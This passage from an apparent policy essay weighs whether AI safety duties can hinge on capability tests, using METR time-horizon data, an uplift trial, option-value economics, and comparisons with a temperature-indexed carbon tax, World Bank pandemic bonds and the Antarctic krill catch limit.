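Testing is also slow. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and the developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. By the time the results appeared, Anthropic's best model was Opus 4.6, which no participant had used. The organiser writing for METR therefore proposed running large trials perhaps twice a year and testing each model with question sets in between. If a trial went badly, a developer could then tighten the safeguards on a released model,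 unless it had already published the model's weights.

Even so, the trial surprised most of the specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction) who had forecast its outcome. On average they had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group to finish. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Officials would therefore still have to judge how much danger a clear laboratory result implied.

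### Measuring the ability to do AI research

In biology, an assessor can at least count a physical result. Another of Karnofsky's tripwires, a model that can do the work of a leading company's research teams, is harder to test. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. A model with a time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

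As models improved, they began to complete nearly all of METR's tasks, and the measure lost precision. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that few of the tasks were very long and that the human completion times for many of those were guesses. METR (2026) warned in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

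METR has since added harder tasks. Its original results had shown time horizons doubling every four months, and the update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure" (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler the same month found that estimates of the pace of improvement were much more reliable than estimates of the time horizons themselves (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). Handling the human completion times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in those times could move a model's time horizon by a factor of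 2.3 in either direction.

How much this matters depends on how the estimate is used. If time horizons double every four months, an error by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date on which models cross a given threshold by about five months, which a planner might tolerate. The interval that Cotra quoted spans more than a year of progress at that pace. If a law had imposed duties at a time horizon of 20 hours, nobody could have said whether it covered Opus 4.6.

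Research also includes work that computers cannot grade, such as choosing which question to pursue. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its own staff judge them. According to Newsroom America's account of an MIT Technology Review report, the staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Matt Putz of METR expected trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A tripwire for automated research therefore depends heavily on the kind of work that tests measure least well.

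### Who declares the threshold crossed

When the evidence is ambiguous, it matters who interprets it. A developer knows its model best and can test it before anyone else. But it also pays for the safeguards and loses sales if it has to delay, so it has a reason to find that a model falls short of the threshold. Karnofsky has described feeling that pressure at Anthropic. A developer might also gain from finding that a model has crossed the threshold, since a warning about the model's dangers advertises its power. In most company frameworks, the developer also writes the threshold and can revise it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed the company's risk reports but noted that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

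An outside evaluator has no model to sell, but a contractor may want the next contract, and a non-profit needs the company's permission to see its data. The terms vary by review. Anthropic, for example, had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report.

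Greater access revealed a disagreement between METR and Anthropic about whether a threshold had been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but says it is "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a threshold has been crossed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even with access to it, researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to read it.

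A government agency could demand the data instead of depending on a developer's goodwill. It could also test models against classified knowledge of weapons, though the public could not then check its reasoning. But officials have interests too. A government that wants its own companies to win a technological race may hesitate to declare their models dangerous, while an official who expects blame for an attack may declare a model dangerous too readily. An agency with few specialists might also rely on the developer's tests, so its finding would not be independent.

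### A trigger precise enough for law

Under a conditional regulation, a court may have to decide whether a duty applied to a particular model on a particular date. A finding that the model had plausibly crossed the threshold would not settle that question. A statute, or an agency acting under one, would therefore have to define the threshold as a test result instead of a capability. The definition would have to cover who the participants are, how long they have, which safeguards evaluators remove and how hard evaluators must try to elicit the model's best performance.

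The result should also be the difference in success rates between a group with the model and a group without it. Karnofsky's example of a tripwire was a success rate above 10 percent with the model's help. The forecasters expected 12 percent of Active Site's internet group to succeed at the harmless version of the task. If they had been right, the novices would have passed the 10 percent mark without a model.

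Measuring such a difference takes more people than anyone has yet recruited. Active Site planned for about 75 participants in each group. Detecting a doubling from the 6.6 percent it observed would take roughly 350 in each, on the same statistical assumptions. Easier tasks would need fewer people but would resemble the real threat less closely.

Some results will be inconclusive however large the trial, so the law has to state in advance what happens then. Suppose a statute had used Anthropic's planning trial and its threshold of 2.8. If the duty applied only when the measured uplift exceeded 2.8, it would not have applied to Opus 4, which measured 2.53. If the duty applied unless the developer could show that the uplift was below 2.8, the same inconclusive result would have brought Opus 4 under it. The rules differ in who bears the burden of proof, and the legislature would have to choose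 between them even if testing improved.

Anthropic's practice shows what the second rule would lead to. Since releasing Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 for every model of similar or greater general ability, which it judges by comparing scores on automated tests. It now reserves the expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. A law could do the same. Cheap tests would identify the models that nobody can show to be safe, the safeguards would apply to those models at once, and a developer that objected could pay for a trial to win an exemption. A court could apply such a trigger without much difficulty. But the duties would begin when tests can no longer show that a model is safe, which is earlier than someone who asked for evidence of danger might have expected.

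## How early must the trigger come?

Since the 1970s, economists have studied the choice between acting early and waiting for better evidence, mostly for land development, pollution and climate change. Some have recently applied the theory to AI.

### Option value

Suppose a government can dam a wild valley now, for a gain of 50, or in ten years, for a gain of 40. Left wild, the valley is equally likely to be worth 0 or 90, and nobody will know which for ten years. Damming it now gains 50 and destroys something worth 45 on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the dam by 5. If the government waits, it will build only if the wild valley proves worthless. It then gains 40 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 20.

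Waiting is the better choice because the dam is irreversible and better information is coming. If no information were coming, the government would do best to build at once. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, established the general point for irreversible developments. Economists call the extra value that the prospect of learning gives to preservation "quasi-option value", or loosely "option value". It does not depend on risk aversion, since the government in the example cares only about averages.

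The option-value argument favours postponing whichever step is hard to reverse, but people disagree about which step that is in AI policy. Nobody can recall published model weights or undo a catastrophe, which suggests holding the technology back until more is known. But the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, for example when firms buy equipment that has only one use. An official who expects a safety law to be hard to repeal can therefore cite option value as a reason to postpone it. Evidence-triggered policies postpone the law while development continues, which makes sense only if the trigger will come before developers do something irreversible.

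When harm builds up over time, the prospect of better evidence can be a reason either to wait or to act early. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a substance that may prove toxic, with damage proportional to the accumulated amount. People consume some of it, scientists report on its toxicity, and people then decide how much more to consume. Expecting the report gives people a reason to "learn then act", putting off any cut in consumption because they can adjust once they know more. But it also makes their later consumption uncertain, since that will depend on the findings, and people who save against an uncertain future would therefore consume less at the start, or "act then learn".

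Which effect is stronger depends on people's risk aversion, which is their dislike of uncertainty, and their prudence, which is their tendency to save more when the future becomes more uncertain. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of learning justifies earlier precaution only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For a standard family of preferences, this means that a number called relative risk aversion must be below 1. They noted that published estimates of this number range from 0.1 to 100.

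In their simulation with a value of 0.5, better information cut early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not remove the toxin faster than it decayed naturally. With a value of 2 and no such limit, better information increased early consumption. Expecting science to improve is therefore not, on its own, a reason to act early or to wait. Irreversible damage favours precaution in their analysis, but they also cited a climate model in which precaution was no longer the best policy when society could not relax its pollution controls.

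### Two economic models of AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. The planner in their model learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In their main example, the planner starts with a 20 percent probability that a disaster will eventually happen and expects that, if it does, it will take 20 years on average. By their formula, that probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40.

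The planner should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay sacrifices relatively little when future gains are growing that fast. This holds only when the potential damage is larger than the technology's output. With smaller damages, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

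In this model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, also thought competitive economies were unlikely to produce the right amount of precaution. As one remedy, Acemoglu and Lensman considered barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. This reverses the usual if-then commitment, because the restrictions come first and evidence of safety lifts them.

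The model covers only adoption, though, while most frontier policy concerns development. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that the technology improves at a rate that doesn't depend on how much people use it, so caution never slows research. They also assumed that people learn only as time passes, but acknowledged that early use might teach them about misuse.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) showed how much depends on that assumption. He called learning without adoption "lab learning" and contrasted it with "learning by doing", in which people discover harms only by using the technology, and discover them sooner when it is more widely used.

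In an example with invented numbers, AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30 percent chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. The planner counts second-period benefits and losses at 90 percent of their value. Full adoption in the first period loses 0.2 on average, so a planner who could learn nothing would refuse. But full adoption also reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is harmless, the planner can safely continue, which adds 0.63 on average, for a total gain of 0.43. If the planner cannot reverse adoption, however, harmful AI stays in use in the second period. This subtracts 0.81 on average and turns the gain into a loss of 0.38.

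Gans concluded that learning by doing is a reason to speed up adoption when adoption is reversible. When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes optimists more careful but can lead a mild pessimist to allow a limited rollout. Lab learning never speeds up adoption in his model, and it gives optimists a reason to delay irreversible adoption.

Capability evaluations are a kind of lab learning, and incident reports come from learning by doing. Gans thought lab learning works best when a product behaves in the world much as it did in the lab, and less well when its effects depend on how people respond. His examples were lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, where a regulator can often see damage and react. With a biological weapon, the first damage a regulator sees could already be catastrophic. In a later paper, Gans found that tools applied after the event, particularly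 liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. But liability deters a company less when the damage would far exceed what it could pay.

### How often may the trigger miss?

Both AI models have a single planner with one estimate of the risk, but the political dispute is between people whose estimates differ. A simple model, invented here for illustration, shows how an evidence trigger affects their disagreement.

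A government can pay for precautions now, at cost C, or wait and pay only if a trigger fires. The danger arrives with probability p and, if nobody prevents it, causes a catastrophe that costs H. The trigger fails to fire with probability m if the danger arrives, and fires falsely with probability f if it doesn't. Precautions taken in time always prevent the catastrophe.

Acting now always costs C. Waiting costs, on average,

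p[(1 − m)C + mH] + (1 − p)fC.

The first part covers a real danger, which the trigger either catches or misses, and the second covers false alarms. Waiting is cheaper than acting now when

m < C(1 − p)(1 − f) / (p(H − C)).

The table gives the highest acceptable miss rate when precaution costs 1 and there are no false alarms.

| Probability of danger | If a catastrophe costs 100 | If a catastrophe costs 1,000 |
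|---|---|---|
| 1% | Any | 9.9% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

If a catastrophe costs 100, someone who puts the danger at 1 percent accepts any miss rate, because acting now is no better than never acting. Someone at 10 percent wants a trigger that misses no more than about one danger in eleven, and someone at 50 percent wants one that misses no more than about one in a hundred. All of them can sign a statement that duties should follow evidence, but they will still disagree about how reliable the trigger must be because they disagree about how likely the danger is.

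Real tests fall far short of the stricter standards. The laboratory trial by Active Site had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success. If a law had treated such a doubling as the danger and that trial as the trigger, the miss rate would have been 64 percent, which is acceptable only to people who put the probability of the danger below about 1.6 percent. Researchers often design trials to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect they are looking for. That would raise the limit to about 5 percent, but many worried experts' estimates would still be above it.

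Sceptics, in turn, object to false alarms. Someone who puts the danger at 0.1 percent would prefer no rule to a trigger that fires falsely more than about 10 percent of the time, even if it never missed a real danger. So for any trigger, waiting is the best policy only for people whose estimate of the danger falls within a certain range. People with higher estimates would rather act now, and people with lower ones would rather do nothing.

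| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Who prefers this trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | People who put the danger between 0.25% and 4% |
| 5% | 20% | Between 0.2% and 14% |
| 1% | 50% | Between 0.5% and 34% |

The middle row is encouraging for advocates of evidence triggers, because two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 60 could support the same rule. The last row resembles a rule that requires safeguards unless the developer can show they are unnecessary. Such a rule rarely misses real danger, so it gains support from people who are more worried but loses some sceptics. A better test widens the range of estimates at which people could support the rule in both directions, while shifting the burden of proof mostly moves that range.

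Nobody can look up the miss rate, m, for a catastrophe that has never happened, so people may disagree about m as well as p, the probability that a future model will be dangerous. But m is easier to investigate. One check would be the experiment in which a human expert advises novices, because a trial that can't detect a virologist's help is unlikely to detect help from a model that gives equally good advice. No comparable experiment exists for p.

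### Lead time

A trigger that comes too late to be useful counts as a miss. It has to precede the danger by at least the lead time, which is the time needed to detect the capability, decide on a response and put the safeguards in place. Active Site's trial alone took more than a year, so 18 months is a reasonable lead time for a government starting from nothing.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, gives a rough idea of how far a model can advance during those months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon doubles five times in eighteen months, a 32-fold increase, so the trigger must be set at one thirty-second of the dangerous level.

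Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The trigger would have to be set at five hours. According to Cotra, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours, and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, at about 12. If Opus 4.5 had fallen just short of the trigger, no model would have met it until Opus 4.6, when a little over 13 months remained before models became dangerous. Like Anthropic's sixfold buffer, the margin also has to cover the jump from one model to the next.

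The required margin is very sensitive to the pace of AI progress. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and about 135 days in 2025. Progress may speed up further. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the AECI benchmark had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that the cause was uncertain. The last row of the table supposes that growth in time horizons speeds up from its present pace by the same factor of 1.9.

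| Doubling time | Trigger's distance below the dangerous level, for a lead time of 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 6 times |
| 135 days | 2.6 times | 6.5 times | 17 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1.9 months | 9 times | 81 times | About 720 times |

An official who wanted 18 months' warning and set a trigger in 2024 using the historical pace would have placed it at one-sixth of the dangerous level. At the present pace, that trigger would give about nine months' warning. Recent forecasts have not been much steadier. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, which seemed much too conservative by early March. Yet the longest time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, on newer and harder tasks, was 27 hours.

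The scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship was closer to regular above 30 minutes, so the unevenness is less of a concern for a trigger at five hours. Models may also be further along than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks raised models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, or one to two months of progress at the present pace.

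Naam (2026) argued the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the danger depends on messy real work and the same gap applies to that work, a trigger placed at the "dangerous" level on the benchmark would already include the 18-month margin.

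Naam's comparison is a good reason to measure real work as well as benchmarks, but a weak reason to relax a trigger for every threat. He had little data from Anthropic, and an 80 percent success rate is a demanding standard for some threats. While a company wants an assistant that is usually right, a hacker who can try the same attack many times may need only one success.

Setting a trigger earlier brings back part of the forecast that the trigger was supposed to make unnecessary. If the trigger is set at one thirty-second of the dangerous level, a model that reaches it is plainly harmless, and the case for acting rests on a forecast that the trend will continue. Someone who expects progress to stall will consider it a false alarm.

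Shortening the lead time is more promising. If safeguards were designed and tested in advance and a decision could be made within six months, the trigger could be set at about a third of the dangerous level. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, argues that governments should build this kind of capacity now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. In the model above, if preparation cut the miss rate from 20 percent to 5, someone who put the danger at only 1 percent should be willing to spend up to 15 percent of the cost of full precaution on preparation. An early trigger could start the preparation and a later one could start the expensive safeguards, so a false alarm at the first stage would cost little.

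### What the model leaves out

The assumption that precautions work perfectly is the easiest to relax. If they prevent only half the damage, whether the government acts early or late, a miss loses less protection, and the person at 10 percent can accept a miss rate of about 18 percent instead of 9. But hurried safeguards may work less well than ones developers have had years to improve. If early precautions prevent all the damage and late ones prevent 90 percent, the person at 10 percent should act now even if the trigger never misses.

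Unknown dangers are harder to deal with. If a tenth of the total danger comes from capabilities that nobody has listed, the overall miss rate is at least 10 percent, however good the tests are. That is already too high for the person at 10 percent. But this is a reason not to wait only if early precautions would help with unlisted dangers, as strong protection of model weights might.

The model also assumes that the cost C is fixed. Early precautions cost more because they last longer, and they may be badly designed because nobody yet knows what the dangerous AI model will look like. Both are reasons to wait. Precautions that slow down a useful technology also delay or reduce its benefits, and sceptics and worried experts are likely to estimate that loss differently. The probabilities can change too, because developers who dislike a trigger may train or test their models in ways that avoid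 setting it off, which raises the miss rate after the rule takes effect.

The calculation is hardest to rely on when H is very large. If a catastrophe would cost a million times as much as precaution, even someone who puts the danger at 1 percent can accept only about one miss in 10,000. No existing test of a dangerous capability is nearly that reliable, so a person who reasons this way should reject evidence triggers and act now. But the same reasoning would justify expensive precautions against almost any conceivable catastrophe that nobody could rule out, which is why many officials are reluctant to adopt it.

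## What happened when other fields tied policy to later evidence?

Economists, development banks and fisheries regulators have also designed policies that depend on later evidence. Three are useful comparisons for AI: a carbon tax that rises only if the atmosphere warms, pandemic bonds that pay out only once an outbreak reaches a certain size, and a limit on catches of Antarctic krill. The tax is only a proposal, so it shows how such a rule might appeal to opponents but not how it would perform. The bonds and the krill limit took effect, and both have been triggered.

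### A carbon tax that follows the temperature

Ross McKitrick, an economist at the University of Guelph and a critic of mainstream climate policy, thought both sides of the climate dispute might accept a small tax on carbon dioxide if the revenue went to cutting other taxes, but would disagree about how fast to raise it. People who expect dangerous warming want a commitment to rapid increases, while people who don't would see any planned increase as a cash grab. In *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions* (2013), he argued that a government could tie the tax to temperature. Sceptics would expect the tax to stay low, worried people would expect it to climb, and whichever side was right would get the policy it wanted.

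The economics website Econlib quoted an early version of the formula, which McKitrick called the T3 tax:

Tax in US dollars per tonne of CO2 = 20 × T

T is the temperature anomaly in the tropical troposphere, meaning the difference in degrees Celsius from a reference level. The tropical troposphere is the air from near the surface up to about 16 kilometres. McKitrick took the anomaly from two satellite records and averaged it over three years. With the data available then, the tax came to $4.70, which implies an anomaly of 0.235 degrees.

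The UN's climate science panel expected the region to warm by 0.2 to 1.2 degrees a decade. In *Let policy follow science*, McKitrick calculated that the tax would therefore rise by $4 to $24 a decade. After thirty years it would be between about $17 and $77, or still $4.70 if the region had not warmed.

Critics objected that the tax is backward-looking, because warming comes after the emissions that cause it. McKitrick (2011), in *A simple state-contingent pricing rule for complex intertemporal externalities*, had described these effects as arriving "over lags of uncertain length". He replied in 2013 that climate models predict earlier and stronger warming in the tropical troposphere than at the surface, which makes the troposphere a leading indicator. He also argued that investors consider future taxes even if the formula is backward-looking. A firm planning a pulp mill cares about the tax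 in ten years, when the mill will be running at full capacity. If traders could buy contracts fixing the cost of the tax up to 30 years ahead, the contract prices would provide a public forecast by people with money at stake.

The second reply works for a firm deciding whether to build a mill, but not for fuel that people burn today. A power station pays this year's rate on this year's coal, however much warming that coal eventually causes. Its owner might burn more now, before the rate goes up. Investors would also have to trust later governments to keep the formula when the tax became expensive. If they didn't, they would be guessing what politicians would do again, which McKitrick wanted to prevent.

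The first reply depends on the climate models being right about the tropical troposphere. If they were wrong there but right about the surface, the tax would stay low while the surface warmed. AI benchmarks carry a similar risk.

McKitrick's conditions also make the bargain less even than it looks. He insisted that the tax replace other carbon regulation, and he conceded that a low tax would not force emissions down. People worried about warming would therefore give up the existing rules at once, in exchange for a tax that would do little until the temperature rose. In his foreword, the economist David Henderson saw no sign that any government was seriously considering relying mainly on a uniform carbon tax. Under an AI bill that combined a capability trigger with a ban on all other AI rules, people worried about AI would have to make much the same concession.

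### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after the Ebola crisis in West Africa showed how hard it was to raise money quickly during an outbreak. In 2017 it sold bonds to investors and arranged similar contracts, called swaps, with insurance companies. Together these provided up to $425 million of cover. Donors paid the premiums. If an outbreak met certain criteria, the investors and insurers lost money, which went to the world's poorest countries.

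For a coronavirus, the maximum payout was $195.84 million. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the criteria, all of which an outbreak had to meet:

- There had been at least 250 cases.
- At least 250 people had died in countries eligible for the World Bank's loans or grants.
- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- More than one country had recorded 20 or more deaths.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20 percent of all cases.
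- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially, according to AIR Worldwide, an independent risk-modelling company.

The 2020 timetable below counts from 31 December 2019, the date Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds* gives for the start of the COVID-19 outbreak.

| Date | What happened | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | The 12-week wait ended | 84 |
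| 31 March | The outbreak first met the growth criterion | 91 |
| 17 April | AIR reported that the outbreak had met every criterion | 108 |
| 27 April | The facility's steering body divided the money among 64 countries | 118 |
| 30 September | The last of the money had reached them | 274 |

The 12-week wait made any payment before late March impossible, but Devex's *A 'hunger pandemic,' ODA levels in flux* identifies growth as the final criterion. If AIR was already applying the growth test before 24 March, abolishing the wait would not have brought the payment forward. When an outbreak has to meet every criterion, the payment date depends on the last one met, so adding a criterion can delay a payment but cannot speed it up.

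The growth test was slow partly because it ignored the virus's growth in rich countries. The calculation also took time, because AIR compared each week's data with the following week's and published the result three days after the second week ended. The relevant fortnight ran from 31 March to 13 April, so the report was dated 16 April, more than two weeks after the outbreak had met the criterion.

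Judging by reported cases, the payment was triggered late in the global outbreak but fairly early in the poorest countries' own epidemics. The World Bank pointed out that these countries had reported only 4,653 cases when the outbreak met all the criteria, or 0.62 percent of the world total, although poor countries with few tests probably missed many cases. The same figures imply about 750,000 reported cases worldwide, and by then the chance to help the poorest countries prepare had largely gone. The rules did not allow countries to use the money for preparedness anyway, and a country next to an outbreak received nothing until it had cases of its own.

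The facility also had a smaller cash window, which released money when the steering body approved a request. It paid $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, releasing the money within days of approval. The World Bank had begun formally monitoring the second outbreak for an insurance payout, but the money came from the cash window. Officials using their judgement were faster than a formula, although donors had to trust that judgement. Bond investors want criteria that leave no room for judgement, and stricter criteria keep premiums down by making a payout less likely.

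The donors did get value for their money. They paid $107.2 million in premiums, and Meenan noted in *The future of pandemic financing* that the payout exceeded all the public money invested in the facility. Even so, the World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

### The Antarctic krill limit

Krill are small, shrimp-like animals eaten by whales, seals and penguins. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), an international body that decides by consensus, manages the fishery. In 1991 it limited the catch in the southwest Atlantic to 1.5 million tonnes a season. According to CCAMLR's later account, its members recognised that ships might concentrate in a few places and damage the ecosystem there. They therefore agreed that if catches exceeded 620,000 tonnes, CCAMLR would have to set limits for smaller areas.

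CCAMLR's members set the figure by adding together the largest catch that ships had ever taken in each part of the region, not by calculating how much fishing the ecosystem could stand (*Fishery Report 2025*, CCAMLR, 2026). Trathan, Friedlaender and colleagues concluded in *The fishery for Antarctic krill* (2025) that the figure had "little scientific basis" in any assessment of the krill stock. Its advantages were that governments could agree on it before anyone had seen damage and that tonnes are easy to count.

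In 1991, reaching the trigger would have obliged CCAMLR to make a decision, but by 2007 it obliged ships to stop fishing. The current version, *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024), allows 5.61 million tonnes a season in principle but holds the catch to 620,000 tonnes "until" CCAMLR has divided the larger amount among smaller areas. In 2009, CCAMLR adopted a second rule to spread those 620,000 tonnes across different areas. For example, ships could take no more than 25 percent, or 155,000 tonnes, from the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula, though this rule, unlike the overall cap, had an expiry date.

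Annual catches rose from 213,656 tonnes in 2010 to 498,350 in 2024. At the end of the 2024 season, the second rule expired because members could not agree to extend it. *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026) reports that China and Russia blocked the renewal, while Australia and the United States blamed a single country without naming it. The next season, ships reached the trigger for the first time, and the fishery closed on 1 August 2025, four months early.

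The cap on the total worked almost exactly as written. Ships report their catches every five days, and the final figure of 624,918 tonnes was less than 1 percent over the trigger. The excess was about a day and a half's catch at July's rate of fishing. But ships took 359,266 tonnes, more than half the total, from the waters around the Peninsula. This was more than twice what the expired rule had allowed there, and the kind of concentration the trigger was originally meant to prevent.

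According to CCAMLR's report of its October 2025 meeting, some members recalled that the industry's association had voluntarily committed to spreading its catches as the expired rule had required, but that this had not happened. Chile said its fleet had left the Peninsula once the total catch there reached 155,000 tonnes. Ships from other countries continued fishing.

CCAMLR's scientific committee advised that the cap alone was not precautionary and that members urgently needed to spread out the catch. China replied that the concentrated fishing had done no ecological harm and was not a problem CCAMLR needed to address. Russia wanted a scientific assessment of the possible effects before members divided up the catch. China and Russia were asking for evidence of harm, although members had agreed on the trigger without such evidence.

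According to Trathan and colleagues, CCAMLR recognised in 2003 that its monitoring programme might never separate the effects of fishing from natural changes in the ecosystem, at least at the catch levels of the time. A government that waits for this monitoring to prove harm could therefore wait indefinitely.

Norway proposed a new system that would have raised the limit to nearly 1.2 million tonnes, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). Members did not approve it or agree on a way to spread the catch. The fishery reached the trigger again on 12 August 2026. Talks that October also ended without new krill rules, as Heilprin (2026) reported in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*.

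Both the krill industry and a government that wanted stricter rules have found something to praise. WeAreAquaculture's *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second consecutive year* quotes the chief executive of the krill company Aker QRILL as saying that the second closure "demonstrates that the system is working". Australia, which wanted stricter rules, was glad that CCAMLR had refused to raise the cap without better monitoring and protection.

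People who draft triggers can learn most from the difference between the two krill rules. The same governments, deciding by consensus, deadlocked over both. The cap survived because it applied until they agreed on something else, while the rule that spread the catch lapsed because they had to agree to renew it. A drafter who expects disagreement therefore has to choose which side will benefit from a stalemate. But a cautious default does not guarantee a better rule later. The fleet had a strong reason to negotiate, since it was catching only 11 percent of the limit CCAMLR allows in principle, yet two early closures have still not produced an agreement.

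### How AI differs

| | Temperature-indexed tax | Pandemic bonds | Krill trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people measured | Warming in one region of the atmosphere | Cases, deaths, spread and growth | Tonnes caught |
| Lag behind the danger | Years or decades, of uncertain length | At least 12 weeks and 250 deaths | About a week for the catch; unknown for ecological damage |
| Who controlled the measurement | Scientists with no role in the emissions | An independent company using World Health Organization data | Fishing ships, which report to CCAMLR |
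| Was the response automatic? | Yes, by formula | The release of money was, but not its division among countries | The closure was, but not the limits for smaller areas |

The krill trigger most resembles a compute threshold for AI, since both measure the scale of an activity rather than its effects. The pandemic bonds were triggered by observed harm, which made them useful for relief but not for prevention. The tax comes closest to a capability trigger, because it uses a physical sign that is supposed to appear before the damage.

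The tax also responds gradually, unlike most AI proposals, so an error of a tenth of a degree changes the rate by only $2 a tonne. By contrast, Claude Opus 4's result was 2.53 against a threshold of 2.8, and a small error could have changed the verdict. An AI rule could copy the tax by adding inspections, security and limits on access in steps as test results worsened. This would work better for security and monitoring than for releasing a model's weights, which a developer cannot do gradually.

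AI changes much faster than the krill fishery. Krill catches roughly tripled between 2010 and 2025, doubling about every ten years. CCAMLR could fail to agree in 2024, 2025 and 2026 and still be dealing with much the same fishery. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a hundredfold over two years of deadlock. A virus can spread even faster, but time horizons would double less than once during a 12-week wait like the bonds'. For AI, slow political decisions after a trigger are therefore likely to be a bigger problem than a short delay in measurement.

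AI developers also control more of the evidence than the regulated companies did in the other cases. Oil companies don't own the satellites that measure the atmosphere. Krill companies report their own catches, and in 2025 the European Union was still asking for onboard observers, near-real-time tracking and inspection of every ship landing krill. But officials can weigh a cargo of krill when it reaches port, while outsiders have no such check on a developer's internal evidence.

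Even with full access, AI evidence would be less clear than a catch report, because a model's score depends on how its developer trained it and how evaluators test it. The weight of a krill catch does not depend on who measures it, and no power company can lower its tax bill by changing the temperature of the tropical troposphere. The designers of the other three triggers could largely do without the detailed testing rules that an AI trigger needs.

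## What happened when AI companies bound themselves in this way?

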